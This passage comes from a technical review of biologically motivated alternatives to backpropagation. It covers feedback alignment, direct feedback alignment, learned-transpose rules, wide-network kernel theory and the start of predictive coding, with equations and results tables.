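The loss rises at first because $w_1$ and $w_2$ grow when they should shrink. But their growth also enlarges $h_2$. The change in $w_3$ is proportional to the error times $h_2$, so $w_3$ climbs by 0.20, then 0.32, then 0.41. After four updates $w_3$ is positive, and from then on the fixed feedback weight has the right sign because $w_3$ now matches its sign.

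Something similar happens with matrices. Take a linear network with hidden activity $h = W_1 x$ and output $W_2 h$, and let $G$ be the average of $e\,x^{\top}$ over the data, where $e$ is the output error. If $W_1$ starts at zero, one update makes it $-\eta B G$, and the hidden activity becomes $-\eta B G x$. The next update to $W_2$ is the average of $-\eta\, e\, h^{\top}$. If the errors have not changed much, this is

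$$\Delta W_2 \approx \eta^2\, G G^{\top} B^{\top}.$$

So $W_2$ gains a component related to $B^{\top}$, although the two never interact directly. As Lillicrap and colleagues put it, information about $B$ flows into the lower weights through the feedback, and from there into the upper weights through the hidden activity.

This component makes the feedback useful. The signal $Be$ lies within 90 degrees of backpropagation's signal $W_2^{\top}e$ whenever $e^{\top} W_2 B e > 0$. Substituting the new component for $W_2$ gives a multiple of $e^{\top} G G^{\top} B^{\top} B\, e$. With many more hidden units than outputs, $B^{\top}B$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the expression is roughly proportional to $\lVert G^{\top} e \rVert^2$, which cannot be negative.

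Lillicrap and colleagues tested this account by training the lower weights with the upper ones frozen, then the upper weights with the lower ones frozen, then the lower weights again. The hidden layer learned effectively only in the last phase, once the upper weights contained information about $B$.

In their linear test, the angle between the two signals started near 90 degrees and shrank but never reached zero, yet the loss fell as fast as under backpropagation. On MNIST, feedback alignment reached 2.1% error and backpropagation 2.4%. The MNIST result is weak evidence of learned features, since a probe on Alain and Bengio's untrained layers already had an error of 2%. A function-fitting task gives better evidence. A network with two hidden layers did better than a network with one, and a control that froze the deeper network's first layer of weights confirmed that feedback alignment was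 making useful changes to them.

### Skipping the layers in between

Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the layer-by-layer path as well. In direct feedback alignment, each hidden layer has its own random matrix for the output error:

$$\delta_\ell = \left(B_\ell\,\delta_L\right) \odot \phi'(a_\ell).$$

Once the output error is computed, all the layers can update in parallel. In a ten-class classifier, every hidden layer's update uses the same ten error values, however many units the layer has.

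With the usual targets of 0 and 1, the error is negative for the correct class and positive for the others. The feedback therefore pushes all images of a class in a similar direction throughout training. Nøkland argues that this consistency makes alignment easier. He proves that if the update direction for each example stays constant, the updates include a component that improves alignment, but he notes that this does not guarantee convergence.

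He also tested whether direct feedback could improve a layer that others already depended on. He froze the first layer of a small MNIST network at random weights, trained the layers above it by backpropagation until the training error was about 5%, and then unfroze the first layer. With backpropagation, the error fell to zero in about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With direct feedback, it rose at first, as in the three-weight example, and then also fell to zero in about 50 epochs.

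### Align, then memorise

Alignment requires the upper weights to line up with random numbers, so it is not obvious how they can also take the values that solve the task. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020) worked this out in *Align, then memorise* for a network with one hidden layer and one output, where the two forms of feedback alignment are the same. They train this network to match the outputs of a second, fixed network of the same kind, and derive equations that predict the first network's test error throughout training.

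Learning has two phases. In the alignment phase, the output weights grow in the direction of the feedback vector until they are parallel to it. The hidden layer then gets the same update direction as under backpropagation, but the test error plateaus because the output weights are a scaled copy of a random vector. In the memorisation phase, the output weights move away from the feedback vector to fit the data. Among the solutions with zero error, they reach the one that overlaps most with the feedback vector.

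This works because a task usually has several equally good solutions. Flipping the signs of both $w_1$ and $w_3$ leaves the output of the three-weight network unchanged. From the same starting weights, training makes both weights positive if the upper feedback weight is $+1$ and negative if it is $-1$. Refinetti and colleagues call this "degeneracy breaking".

ReLU networks have fewer possible solutions, because flipping a ReLU unit's input weights cannot compensate for flipping its output weight. Suppose the target network has two hidden units, both with positive output weights. The learner then needs at least two hidden units with positive feedback weights. If the signs are random, the chance of that is 25% for a learner with two hidden units and about 96% for one with eight. In simulations, some of the small learners failed, while almost every learner with eight units succeeded.

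The most relevant result on learned features comes from Refinetti and colleagues, who trained networks with four layers of 100 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using different starting weights but the same feedback matrices. The final weights of two such networks had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 under backpropagation. The random feedback thus largely determines which of many similar solutions a network reaches, even though the training loss follows nearly the same curve as under backpropagation.

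### Convolutions and larger tests

Refinetti and colleagues trace the trouble with convolutional networks to the alignment phase. They find that alignment in deep linear networks depends on how well conditioned certain matrices are, meaning how evenly they stretch different directions. A convolution applies one small filter at every position in an image. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* that a convolution written as a full matrix repeats the same few numbers in a fixed pattern, which a random feedback matrix lacks. The forward weights have too little freedom to align with such a matrix. A 3 × 3 convolution between two 64-channel layers has about 37,000 free weights, while the equivalent full matrix for a 32 × 32 image has over four billion entries.

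This argument applies better to direct feedback than to the original layer-by-layer method. That method can use a random convolution for feedback, with the same repeating pattern as the forward one, but it still fails in deep networks. So the structure of convolutions is probably only part of the explanation.

Early tests at larger scale gave mixed results. In 2018 Bartunov and colleagues compared several biologically motivated methods on common benchmarks. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, 2026) reports that they found feedback alignment fell behind backpropagation on deeper networks and harder tasks. Launay, Poli and colleagues revived interest with *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020), which applied direct feedback to tasks from view synthesis to language modelling. Refinetti and colleagues describe the results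 as comparable to fine-tuned backpropagation.

In language modelling, direct feedback did much worse than backpropagation. When Caillon and colleagues followed the same protocol for a transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, backpropagation reached a perplexity of 29.8. Direct feedback reached 52.0 with one feedback signal per transformer block and 93.3 with one per sub-layer. The direct feedback runs still used backpropagation inside the attention layers, so they were not fully local.

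### Worse than untrained blocks

In June 2026 Hao and colleagues tested whether random feedback trains the middle layers of residual networks, whose blocks add their outputs to a running total as transformer blocks do. Their baseline left all the residual blocks at their random starting weights and trained only the layers before and after them. On CIFAR-10, with two blocks, the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Average gradient cosine |
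|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| Untrained random blocks | 34.9% | – |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |

Training the blocks with random feedback was therefore no better than leaving them untrained, and training them with direct feedback was worse. Yet both methods had above-chance accuracy and a positive cosine, which researchers had usually taken as evidence of useful credit assignment.

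The average cosine hid the failure partly because nearly all of the apparent agreement came from one end of the network. In a network with four blocks, feedback alignment averaged 0.23, but its cosine was 0.95 at the block nearest the output and 0.01 at the block nearest the input. Direct feedback averaged 0.10, with 0.39 nearest the input and about zero nearest the output.

The true gradient, which is the cosine's reference, can also become too small to measure. Each block learns to increase the overlap between its output and its feedback signal, and a larger output always gives more overlap. With direct feedback, the running total grew from about $10^2$ to $10^8$ during training. A normalisation layer scaled this total to a standard size before the classifier, so a given change in the total had less and less effect on the loss. The true gradient at the last block shrank from about $10^{-3}$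 to $10^{-9}$. Standard software computes a cosine using a minimum of $10^{-8}$ for the length it divides by, so below that size the reported number is no longer a cosine.

Feedback alignment had a milder version of this problem. One likely reason is that its backward path starts from the exact derivative at the last block, which shrinks as the total grows, whereas direct feedback bypasses the normalisation layer.

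Hao and colleagues then penalised large block outputs. A mild penalty made the true gradient measurable again, but near the output the cosine between it and the direct feedback signal stayed around zero, so the poor alignment was real. A stronger penalty raised the cosine to 0.15 and accuracy to 36.0%, about one percentage point higher than with untrained blocks.

Even a valid cosine predicted accuracy poorly. With the same penalty, a method that trained each layer on the gradient of a learned value estimate had a cosine of 0.68 near the output but reached only 36.0% accuracy. Another method predicted the network's final hidden state from the current layer and took the gradient of the resulting classification loss. Its cosine was lower, at 0.32, but it reached 45.3% accuracy.

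The failure recurred on CIFAR-100, where untrained blocks scored 17.8%, feedback alignment 13.3% and direct feedback 8.8%. It was worse in a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where untrained blocks scored 57.0% and neither method exceeded 26%. These networks are all fairly small, and nothing in their updates limited the size of a block's output. The audit is strong evidence against trusting accuracy and average cosine, but it does not show that random feedback can never train hidden layers. Lillicrap and colleagues' frozen-layer control suggests that it can in shallow networks.

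### Three repairs

Three groups proposed different remedies in 2026. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, argue that the updates cover too few directions. They measure this with the effective rank of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

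The effective rank equals the number of singular values if all are the same size, and approaches 1 if one dominates. In a network with four convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, 100 gradients taken over the course of training had an effective rank close to 100. With feedback alignment, the effective rank ended at 12. The features feeding the classifier also varied in far fewer directions with feedback alignment than with backpropagation.

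To raise the rank, Boeshertz and colleagues used Muon, an optimiser that sets all the nonzero singular values of an update to 1. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 69.5%, and the gradient cosine also rose. The reverse experiment, restricting updates to their two or five largest directions, is probably better evidence for their explanation. It hardly affected backpropagation but was catastrophic for feedback alignment. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity over a batch, helped about as much as Muon, and combining the two worked best in deeper networks. Muon is not a local rule, because it needs a layer's whole update matrix at once. They present it as a way to study what goes wrong rather than as a model of the brain.

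Caillon and colleagues instead let the feedback matrices learn. Their method, GrAPE, uses forward gradients. It perturbs a layer's activations in a random direction $p$, computes the effect $Jp$ on the output, and turns the feedback matrix towards the estimate $(Jp)p^{\top}$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's $n$ activations. They prove that the average cosine between one such estimate and $J$ is at least

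$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\frac{\lVert J \rVert_2}{\lVert J \rVert_F}.$$

This is always positive but can be very small. The ratio of norms is at most 1, so for a layer with 1,024 units the guaranteed value is at most 0.025. The guarantee also applies only to the estimate, not to the feedback matrix trained on it.

In deep networks, GrAPE depends on some backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 with a 20-layer residual network, it raised accuracy only from direct feedback's 20.9% to 24.3%. Adding one batch of ordinary backpropagation per epoch, about 0.5% of all batches, raised GrAPE to 64.8%, close to backpropagation's 68.7%. The same addition raised plain direct feedback to 59.8%. Caillon and colleagues suggest that the extra batch offsets noise in the forward gradients, but direct feedback uses no forward gradients, so this cannot be the full explanation. The result is useful for parallel training,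 but most of the gain comes from the small amount of backpropagation, which GrAPE aims to replace.

The third remedy starts from the fact that a feedback matrix is the same for every input, while the true Jacobian changes with the input. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attach a small network $G_\ell$ to each layer, train it to predict the label from that layer's activations, and use its Jacobian as the feedback:

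$$\delta_\ell = \left(J_{G_\ell}(h_\ell)^{\top}\,\delta_L\right) \odot \phi'(a_\ell).$$

A stop-gradient prevents the training of $G_\ell$ from changing the main network directly. $G_\ell$ is nearly an auxiliary head, except that the layer learns from the error at the main network's output rather than from the head's own error.

Learning the feedback and making it nonlinear both improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network reached 72.7% accuracy with fixed linear feedback, 73.8% with learned linear feedback, 76.0% with fixed nonlinear feedback, and 85.4% with learned nonlinear feedback. Linear probes also recovered more class information from the middle and later layers than with other direct-feedback methods, and the trend across layers was closer to backpropagation's.

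Lin and colleagues also report the best ImageNet results of the three groups, 61.3% for the residual network and 66.3% for a small vision transformer. Backpropagation reached 69.2% and 73.6%, and plain direct feedback reached 44.2% and 0.7%. But their method divided each network into only three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Using more blocks lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the residual network scored 85.4% with four blocks and 81.5% with sixteen.

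All three groups tested residual networks on CIFAR-100, although the networks and training recipes differ:

| Repair | Fixed random feedback | With repair | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon and batch normalisation (Boeshertz and colleagues) | 1.4% | 46.1% | 76.8% |
| GrAPE, no backpropagation batches (Caillon and colleagues) | 20.9% | 24.3% | 68.7% |
| Nonlinear feedback, sixteen blocks (Lin and colleagues) | 15.2% | 50.5% | 68.0% |

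Each repair helps, but the remaining gap is at least 17 points in every row.

### Learning the transpose

A more direct solution to weight transport is to train the feedback weights to match the forward ones. Weight mirrors do this with noise. If the input $x$ to a layer is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the output is $y = Wx$, then the average of $x\,y^{\top}$ is $\sigma^2 W^{\top}$. A feedback synapse that accumulates the product of the activities at its two ends therefore learns the transposed weight, up to scale. This requires a separate phase in which the network processes noise instead of data.

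The Kolen–Pollack rule, from 1994, needs no extra phase. It gives the forward and feedback weights the same increment $\Delta$ and the same decay $\lambda$:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\lambda)W + \Delta, \qquad B \leftarrow (1-\lambda)B + \Delta^{\top}.$$

Subtracting one update from the other cancels the equal increments, so the difference $W^{\top} - B$ is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ at every step. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it falls to 1% of its starting size after about 460 steps, regardless of the data. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* describes an older proposal by Zipser and Rumelhart that used equal increments without the decay, so the weights had to start out equal.

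Both methods can work well, and Caillon and colleagues acknowledge that weight mirrors can approach backpropagation's accuracy. But the error still travels back one layer at a time, so update locking remains. These methods therefore matter more for neuroscience and unusual hardware than for parallel training.

Spiking neurons offer another source of information about the forward weights. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) used the discontinuity that spiking introduces to learn the backward weights, and its method outperformed feedback alignment on several image tasks, including CIFAR-10. A newer method, spike-based alignment learning, uses random variation in spike timing. If the connection from one neuron to another is stronger than the connection back, the first neuron causes the second to fire more often than the second causes the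 first to fire. Each synapse can detect this imbalance in the spikes it receives and adjust to reduce it. According to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), the method did much better at image recognition than models that could not correct such asymmetries, though backpropagation remained the most accurate.

All of these rules assume that each forward neuron is already paired with its feedback counterpart. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that assumption in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*. The work, from MIT, appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Their method uses separate forward and backward streams of neurons, which may differ in size. Random connections between the streams carry teaching signals without driving activity, and every connection learns by a local rule.

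Liao and colleagues prove that the connections between the streams become transposes of each other if they learn at the same rate. The proof is essentially the Kolen–Pollack argument, in which equal increments cancel and the difference between the two sets of weights decays. They do not prove that the backward stream as a whole comes to match the forward one, which is the condition under which the updates approximate gradient descent. They only observe this match in successful runs.

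On CIFAR-10 the method scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation, 49.4% for weight mirrors, 48.2% for Kolen–Pollack and 47.9% for feedback alignment. The small lead over backpropagation means little at such low accuracy, where even feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback weights, is only 2.5 points behind backpropagation. An ablation gives better evidence that learning the circuit matters. When only the forward weights could change, the network did no better than a linear model, at about 40%.

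Depth remains the main difficulty. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the work, Huh (2026) points out that the backward stream ignores whether each forward unit was active, and that small mismatches compound from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues show a stable run with three hidden layers, but also one with four that diverged as the mismatch rose sharply in an early layer.

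## How the learning rule changes features in very wide networks

The experiments with random feedback differ in architecture, depth and optimiser, so it is hard to tell how much of each result comes from the learning rule. Theory allows a cleaner comparison because randomness in the starting weights averages out as layers grow wider, making the whole course of training predictable at infinite width. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) uses this limit to compare five rules: gradient descent (using backpropagation), feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment, an error-modulated Hebbian rule and gated linear networks. A gated linear network replaces the activation function with gates that switch each unit's linear response on or off. The gates depend on a fixed random projection of the input, so training does not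 change them.

### From similarities to learning

A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, like the tables that CKA compares. The feature kernel of a layer with $N$ units is

$$\Phi_\ell(x, x') = \frac{1}{N}\, h_\ell(x) \cdot h_\ell(x').$$

If this table changes during training, the layer has learned features. A second kernel describes how training on one input changes the output for another. Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, and leave out scale factors. Let $g_\ell(x)$ be the derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $a_\ell$, and let $\tilde g_\ell(x)$ be the backward signal that the learning rule uses in its place. If $\Delta_\nu$ is the target minus the output for training example $x_\nu$, each rule changes the weights by

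$$\frac{dW_\ell}{dt} = \sum_\nu \Delta_\nu\, \tilde g_\ell(x_\nu)\, h_{\ell-1}(x_\nu)^{\top}.$$

A small change $dW_\ell$ moves the output at $x$ by $g_\ell(x)^{\top} dW_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}(x)$. Substituting the update and adding up the layers gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_\nu K(x, x_\nu)\,\Delta_\nu, \qquad K(x,x') = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Phi_{\ell-1}(x,x')\;\tilde G_\ell(x,x'),$$

where $\tilde G_\ell(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\, g_\ell(x)\cdot\tilde g_\ell(x')$. The sum $K$ is the effective neural tangent kernel. In each term, the first factor measures how similar the two inputs are when they reach the layer's weights, and the second measures how well the rule's backward signal agrees with the true gradient. All five rules train the readout with its exact gradient, so its second factor is always 1.

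With one input, the kernel is a single number. In the three-weight network, the true derivatives of the output are $g = (-2, -1, 1)$, and the activations entering the three weights are $1$, $0.5$ and $1$. Backpropagation gives $K = 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25$. Feedback alignment with both feedback weights at $+1$ has $\tilde g = (1, 1, 1)$, so $K = -2 - 0.25 + 1 = -1.25$. A negative $K$ moves the output away from its target, which is why the loss rose at first. After four updates, all three terms in the sum are positive and $K$ is about 11.

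### Lazy and rich training

The scale of the network's output affects how much the kernels change. Bordelon and Pehlevan divide the output by a number $\gamma_0$ and adjust the learning rate to compensate. When $\gamma_0$ is very small, tiny changes in the hidden activity are enough to fit the targets. In this lazy regime, the feature kernels stay at their starting values, and training only fits a fixed set of features. In the rich regime, where $\gamma_0$ is larger, the network has to change its features substantially to fit the same targets. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in finite networks, where shrinking the output promotes feature learning and enlarging it makes training lazy.

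In the lazy limit, the choice of backward signal determines which layers contribute to $K$:

| Rule | Backward signal at a hidden layer | Terms in the lazy kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | True gradient | All layers |
| Feedback alignment | Error sent through fixed matrices that have correlation $\rho$ with the starting forward weights | Layer $\ell$'s term, multiplied by $\rho^{L-\ell}$ |
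| Direct feedback alignment | Fixed random vector times the activation slope | Readout only |
| Error-modulated Hebb | The layer's own activity times the error | Readout only |
| Gated linear network | True gradient, with fixed gates as slopes | All layers, equally |

Standard feedback alignment has $\rho = 0$, meaning that the feedback weights are independent of the forward weights. The entries of $g_\ell$ and $\tilde g_\ell$ then agree in sign as often as they disagree, so their average product shrinks towards zero as the layer widens. Every hidden layer's term vanishes, and the network learns as if it were training only its readout, on random features. In the lazy regime the alignment never improves, because it depends on changes in the hidden activity.

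Song, Xu and Lafferty (2021), in *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, simulated two-layer networks and found that alignment vanished as the hidden layer widened unless they penalised large weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations suggest that the penalty helps by steadily erasing the random starting weights, so the learned part makes up more of what remains.

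Initializing the feedback weights with a partial correlation to the forward weights helps, but mostly near the output. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ and ten weight matrices, the first matrix's term has a factor of $0.5^9$, or about 0.002. Gated linear networks avoid this problem only because they send errors back through the current forward weights, so they still require weight transport.

### Why unrelated feedback can change features more

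In the rich regime, the hidden terms can grow. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that in this regime, counterintuitively, feedback weights that start out less correlated with the forward weights produce more feature learning.

A linear network with one hidden layer shows why. Suppose the training inputs have no similarity to each other, so that the feature kernel starts as the identity matrix. Training by gradient descent or feedback alignment then changes it only in the direction of the targets. Let $H$ be the kernel's size in that direction, $\tilde G$ the overlap between the true and substitute backward signals, $\Delta$ the remaining error, and $a$ the overlap between the hidden activity and the feedback weights. At the start $H = 1$, $\tilde G = \rho$, $a = 0$ and $\Delta = y$, the size of the targets. Under feedback alignment,

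$$\frac{da}{dt} = \gamma_0\Delta, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = 2\gamma_0 a\Delta, \qquad \frac{d\tilde G}{dt} = \gamma_0 a\Delta, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -(H + \tilde G)\,\Delta.$$

The first three equations give $H = 1 + a^2$ and $\tilde G = \rho + a^2/2$. Substituting these into the fourth and integrating until the error reaches zero gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^3 + (1+\rho)\,a = \gamma_0\, y.$$

A larger $\rho$ therefore gives a smaller final $a$, so the features change less. By the first equation, $a$ is $\gamma_0$ times the error accumulated over training. With correlated feedback, the hidden layer helps to reduce the error from the start, so the error disappears sooner and less of it accumulates.

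Gradient descent ends at $H = \sqrt{1 + \gamma_0^2 y^2}$. For two values of $\gamma_0 y$, the results are:

| Rule | Final $H$, $\gamma_0 y = 2.5$ | Final $\tilde G$, $\gamma_0 y = 2.5$ | Final $H$, $\gamma_0 y = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.69 | 2.69 | 10.0 |
| Feedback alignment, $\rho = 1$ | 2.00 | 1.50 | 6.0 |
| Feedback alignment, $\rho = 0$ | 2.76 | 0.88 | 7.1 |

At $\gamma_0 y = 2.5$, unrelated feedback changes the features slightly more than gradient descent does, although its backward signal overlaps least with the true gradient. At $\gamma_0 y = 10$, gradient descent changes the features much more than unrelated feedback does, because its backward signal grows with the readout weights while fixed feedback stays the same size.

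If there are two training inputs with equal and opposite targets, the feature kernel under unrelated feedback changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.88 & -0.88 \\ -0.88 & 1.88 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs start out unrelated, and training pushes their representations in opposite directions. With $\rho = 1$ the off-diagonal entries reach only $-0.5$. This is a good reason not to measure feature learning by agreement with the gradient, but it does not show that unrelated feedback gives better features. Bordelon and Pehlevan left open how well the rules generalise at different values of $\gamma_0$.

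Simulations of finite networks matched the theory closely. In a linear network with three hidden layers, a larger $\rho$ sped up early training and increased the overlap with the true gradient, but left every layer's kernel less aligned with the targets. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained on ten random inputs, feedback alignment with $\rho = 0$ started with the lowest alignment between $K$ and the targets but finished with higher alignment than gradient descent. Direct feedback alignment also learned features. In a tanh network with three hidden layers of 4,000 units, raising $\gamma_0$ sped up training and increased agreement with the gradient, and the last hidden layer's kernel came to consist almost entirely of the target direction.

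### An error without a sign

The Hebbian rule in the comparison multiplies the usual Hebbian update by the squared error for each example. Bordelon and Pehlevan added this factor because a plain Hebbian rule would keep changing the weights after the network had learned the task. Using the error without squaring it would reverse the Hebbian update whenever the error was negative, and a linear network trained this way could fit only positive targets.

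Squaring the error keeps training stable but removes the error's sign, so the hidden layers get the same update whether the output is too high or too low. In the example with two inputs, the diagonal entries of the kernel grow equally while the off-diagonal entries stay at zero, so the layer never learns to separate the inputs by target. Bordelon and Pehlevan found very little alignment between the Hebbian kernels and the task, and most of the useful learning took place in the last layer. This result does not apply to every Hebbian rule with an error term, since some, such as error diffusion, keep the sign.

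### A conserved quantity

Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, found a constraint on feedback alignment that holds at any width. Take one ReLU unit with incoming weights $u$, outgoing weights $v$ and feedback weights $b$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal in the layer above, and let $x$ now stand for the unit's input. In the limit of very small steps, training changes the weights by

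$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\sum \delta\, h, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -\sum (b\cdot\delta)\,\phi'(a)\,x,$$

where the sums run over the training examples. Now take the dot product of the first equation with $b$ and of the second with $u$. Because $u \cdot x = a$, and $\phi'(a)\,a = h$ for a ReLU, both right-hand sides become $-\sum (b\cdot\delta)\,h$. It follows that

$$v \cdot b - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2 = \text{constant}.$$

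The outgoing weights can therefore gain overlap with the feedback weights only if the incoming weights grow. The law also holds for linear units. In the three-weight network, the corresponding quantity is $w_3 - \tfrac12 w_2^2$. It stays between $-3.00$ and $-3.05$ over the four updates, even though $w_3$ changes sign. The drift comes from the finite step size. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solution has the same form, since $H$ grows exactly twice as fast as $\tilde G$.

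Robertson and Koyejo call this implicit regularisation, meaning a constraint that comes from the training method rather than from a term in the loss. With suitable starting weights and a single output, this constraint keeps the cosine between the readout weights and their feedback weights above $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of weights. The guarantee is weak in a wide network, since the bound is only about 0.03 for 1,000 weights. They acknowledge that their theory bounds the alignment but does not directly explain why it increases. They prove that two-layer networks converge, but only on data that a linear classifier can separate.

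Implicit regularisation from feedback alignment is not always helpful. In *Convergence Analysis and Implicit Regularization of Feedback Alignment for Deep Linear Networks*, Girotti, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2021) found that some starting weights lead shallow linear networks to learn negligible components of a task before the main ones. They call this "implicit anti-regularization". Other starting weights give roughly the opposite order.

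The experiments say little about whether the constraint improves generalisation. Robertson and Koyejo trained two-layer networks on MNIST with 20% of the training labels wrong, and the networks generalised despite fitting the wrong labels. But networks trained by gradient descent did so too, so feedback alignment need not be the reason. Their tests on subsets of CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network are more informative:

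| Feedback weights | 10 classes | 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.2% | 32.6% |
| Copy of the starting forward weights | 61.6% | 34.1% |
| Signs of the current forward weights | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Exact transpose (gradient descent) | 75.8% | 50.6% |

The second row corresponds to $\rho = 1$. It beats random feedback, although Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory predicts less feature learning for it. Robertson and Koyejo did not measure how far the features moved, so the result does not test the prediction. Most of the improvement comes from keeping the signs up to date, which is a partial form of weight transport.

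### Finite, deep and practical networks

Infinite width is a better approximation for shallow networks than for deep ones. For a single input in the lazy regime, Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that the feature kernel of layer $\ell$ in a ReLU network has a mean of 1 and a variance of about $5\ell/N$ across random initializations. With $N = 1{,}000$ units per layer, the standard deviation is 0.22 at layer 10. At layer 100 it would be about 0.7, too large for the approximation to be reliable. The errors in $K$ are also larger when $\rho$ is small, which is the case of most interest for random feedback.

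Their comparison also leaves out attention, normalisation layers and adaptive optimisers. They derived equations for convolutional networks but did not solve them. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) later solved the convolutional equations numerically for gradient descent with very small steps, and the predictions matched a two-layer network.

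Other groups have extended infinite-width theory to more local rules. Target propagation gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2024) found in *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width* that this rule favours feature learning over lazy training. In predictive coding, activities settle before the weights change. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) shows that predictive coding converges to backpropagation in suitably scaled wide linear networks.

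Deep convolutional networks do less well than the theory's examples. Boeshertz and colleagues note that adding channels narrows the gap between feedback alignment and backpropagation, but a large gap remains in deep enough networks. They link the poor performance to features that vary in too few directions, whereas in Bordelon and Pehlevan's simulations a kernel with one dominant direction was a sign of success. The number of targets probably explains the difference. One direction is enough for a single output, but a linear readout needs at least nine directions to represent ten independent class averages around their common mean.

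Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) come closest to a finite-width test in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*. They trained tanh networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST. Each of the ten outputs started near 0.5, although each class makes up only about a tenth of the images, so nearly every image produced a similar error. Direct feedback sent this shared error to the hidden units and pushed each unit in the same direction for all images until many saturated. Variation between images in the top hidden layer fell to 3% of its starting value, compared with 83% under backpropagation, and training stalled for several hundred updates.

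Training changed the features greatly but did not make them more useful. A linear readout fitted to the collapsed features still classified 88.6% of images correctly, compared with 89.3% before training, so most of the class information had survived. But the differences between images had shrunk about sixfold, which made the readout learn about 35 times more slowly. Starting the output biases at values that match the class frequencies largely prevented the collapse on MNIST, though not in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

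Reddy and colleagues also tried aligning the feedback weights with the starting readout, which is similar to raising $\rho$. The shared error faded faster, the total push on the hidden units was 0.12 instead of 4.6 on their scale, and the network learned quickly with little collapse. This fits Bordelon and Pehlevan's explanation that correlated feedback leaves less accumulated error to change the features, although here the smaller change was an advantage. The support is indirect, because realigning the feedback also changed how strongly the shared error drove each unit, and the experiment measured collapse rather than alignment with the task.

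## Settling activities before changing weights: predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In backpropagation and its random-feedback variants, the hidden activities stay at their forward-pass values while an error signal travels to the weights. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation change the activities first. Both hold the output at the correct answer, or nudge it toward that answer, and let the hidden layers settle into a pattern that fits both the input and the answer. Each weight then changes according to the activities of the layers it connects, so information about the target reaches the deep weights through the activities of the layers in between.

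Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. For classification, researchers usually run the predictions the other way, from input to output. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, is a more general method. It obtains a gradient from any system that settles to an equilibrium of an energy function, including a predictive coding network.

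### The energy and how it settles

A predictive coding network treats the activity $h_\ell$ of each layer as a free variable. The layer below predicts it, and the difference is the layer's prediction error. The energy adds up the squared errors:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = h_\ell - \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1}), \qquad E = \tfrac12 \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \varepsilon_\ell \rVert^2.$$

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a machine of sliding nodes joined by springs, where each error is the stretch of one spring. When the input is fixed and the output is free, the forward pass makes every error zero, which gives the lowest possible energy. At test time the network therefore computes the same output as an ordinary feedforward network.

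During training, the target creates an error at the output. The hidden activities then move downhill in energy, with step size $\gamma$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma\left[W_{\ell+1}^{\top}\big(\varepsilon_{\ell+1}\odot\phi'(a_{\ell+1})\big) - \varepsilon_\ell\right], \qquad a_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}h_\ell.$$

The first term moves the layer towards values that predict the next layer better, and the second pulls it back towards what the layer below predicts. When the two balance, the weights take a step down the same energy:

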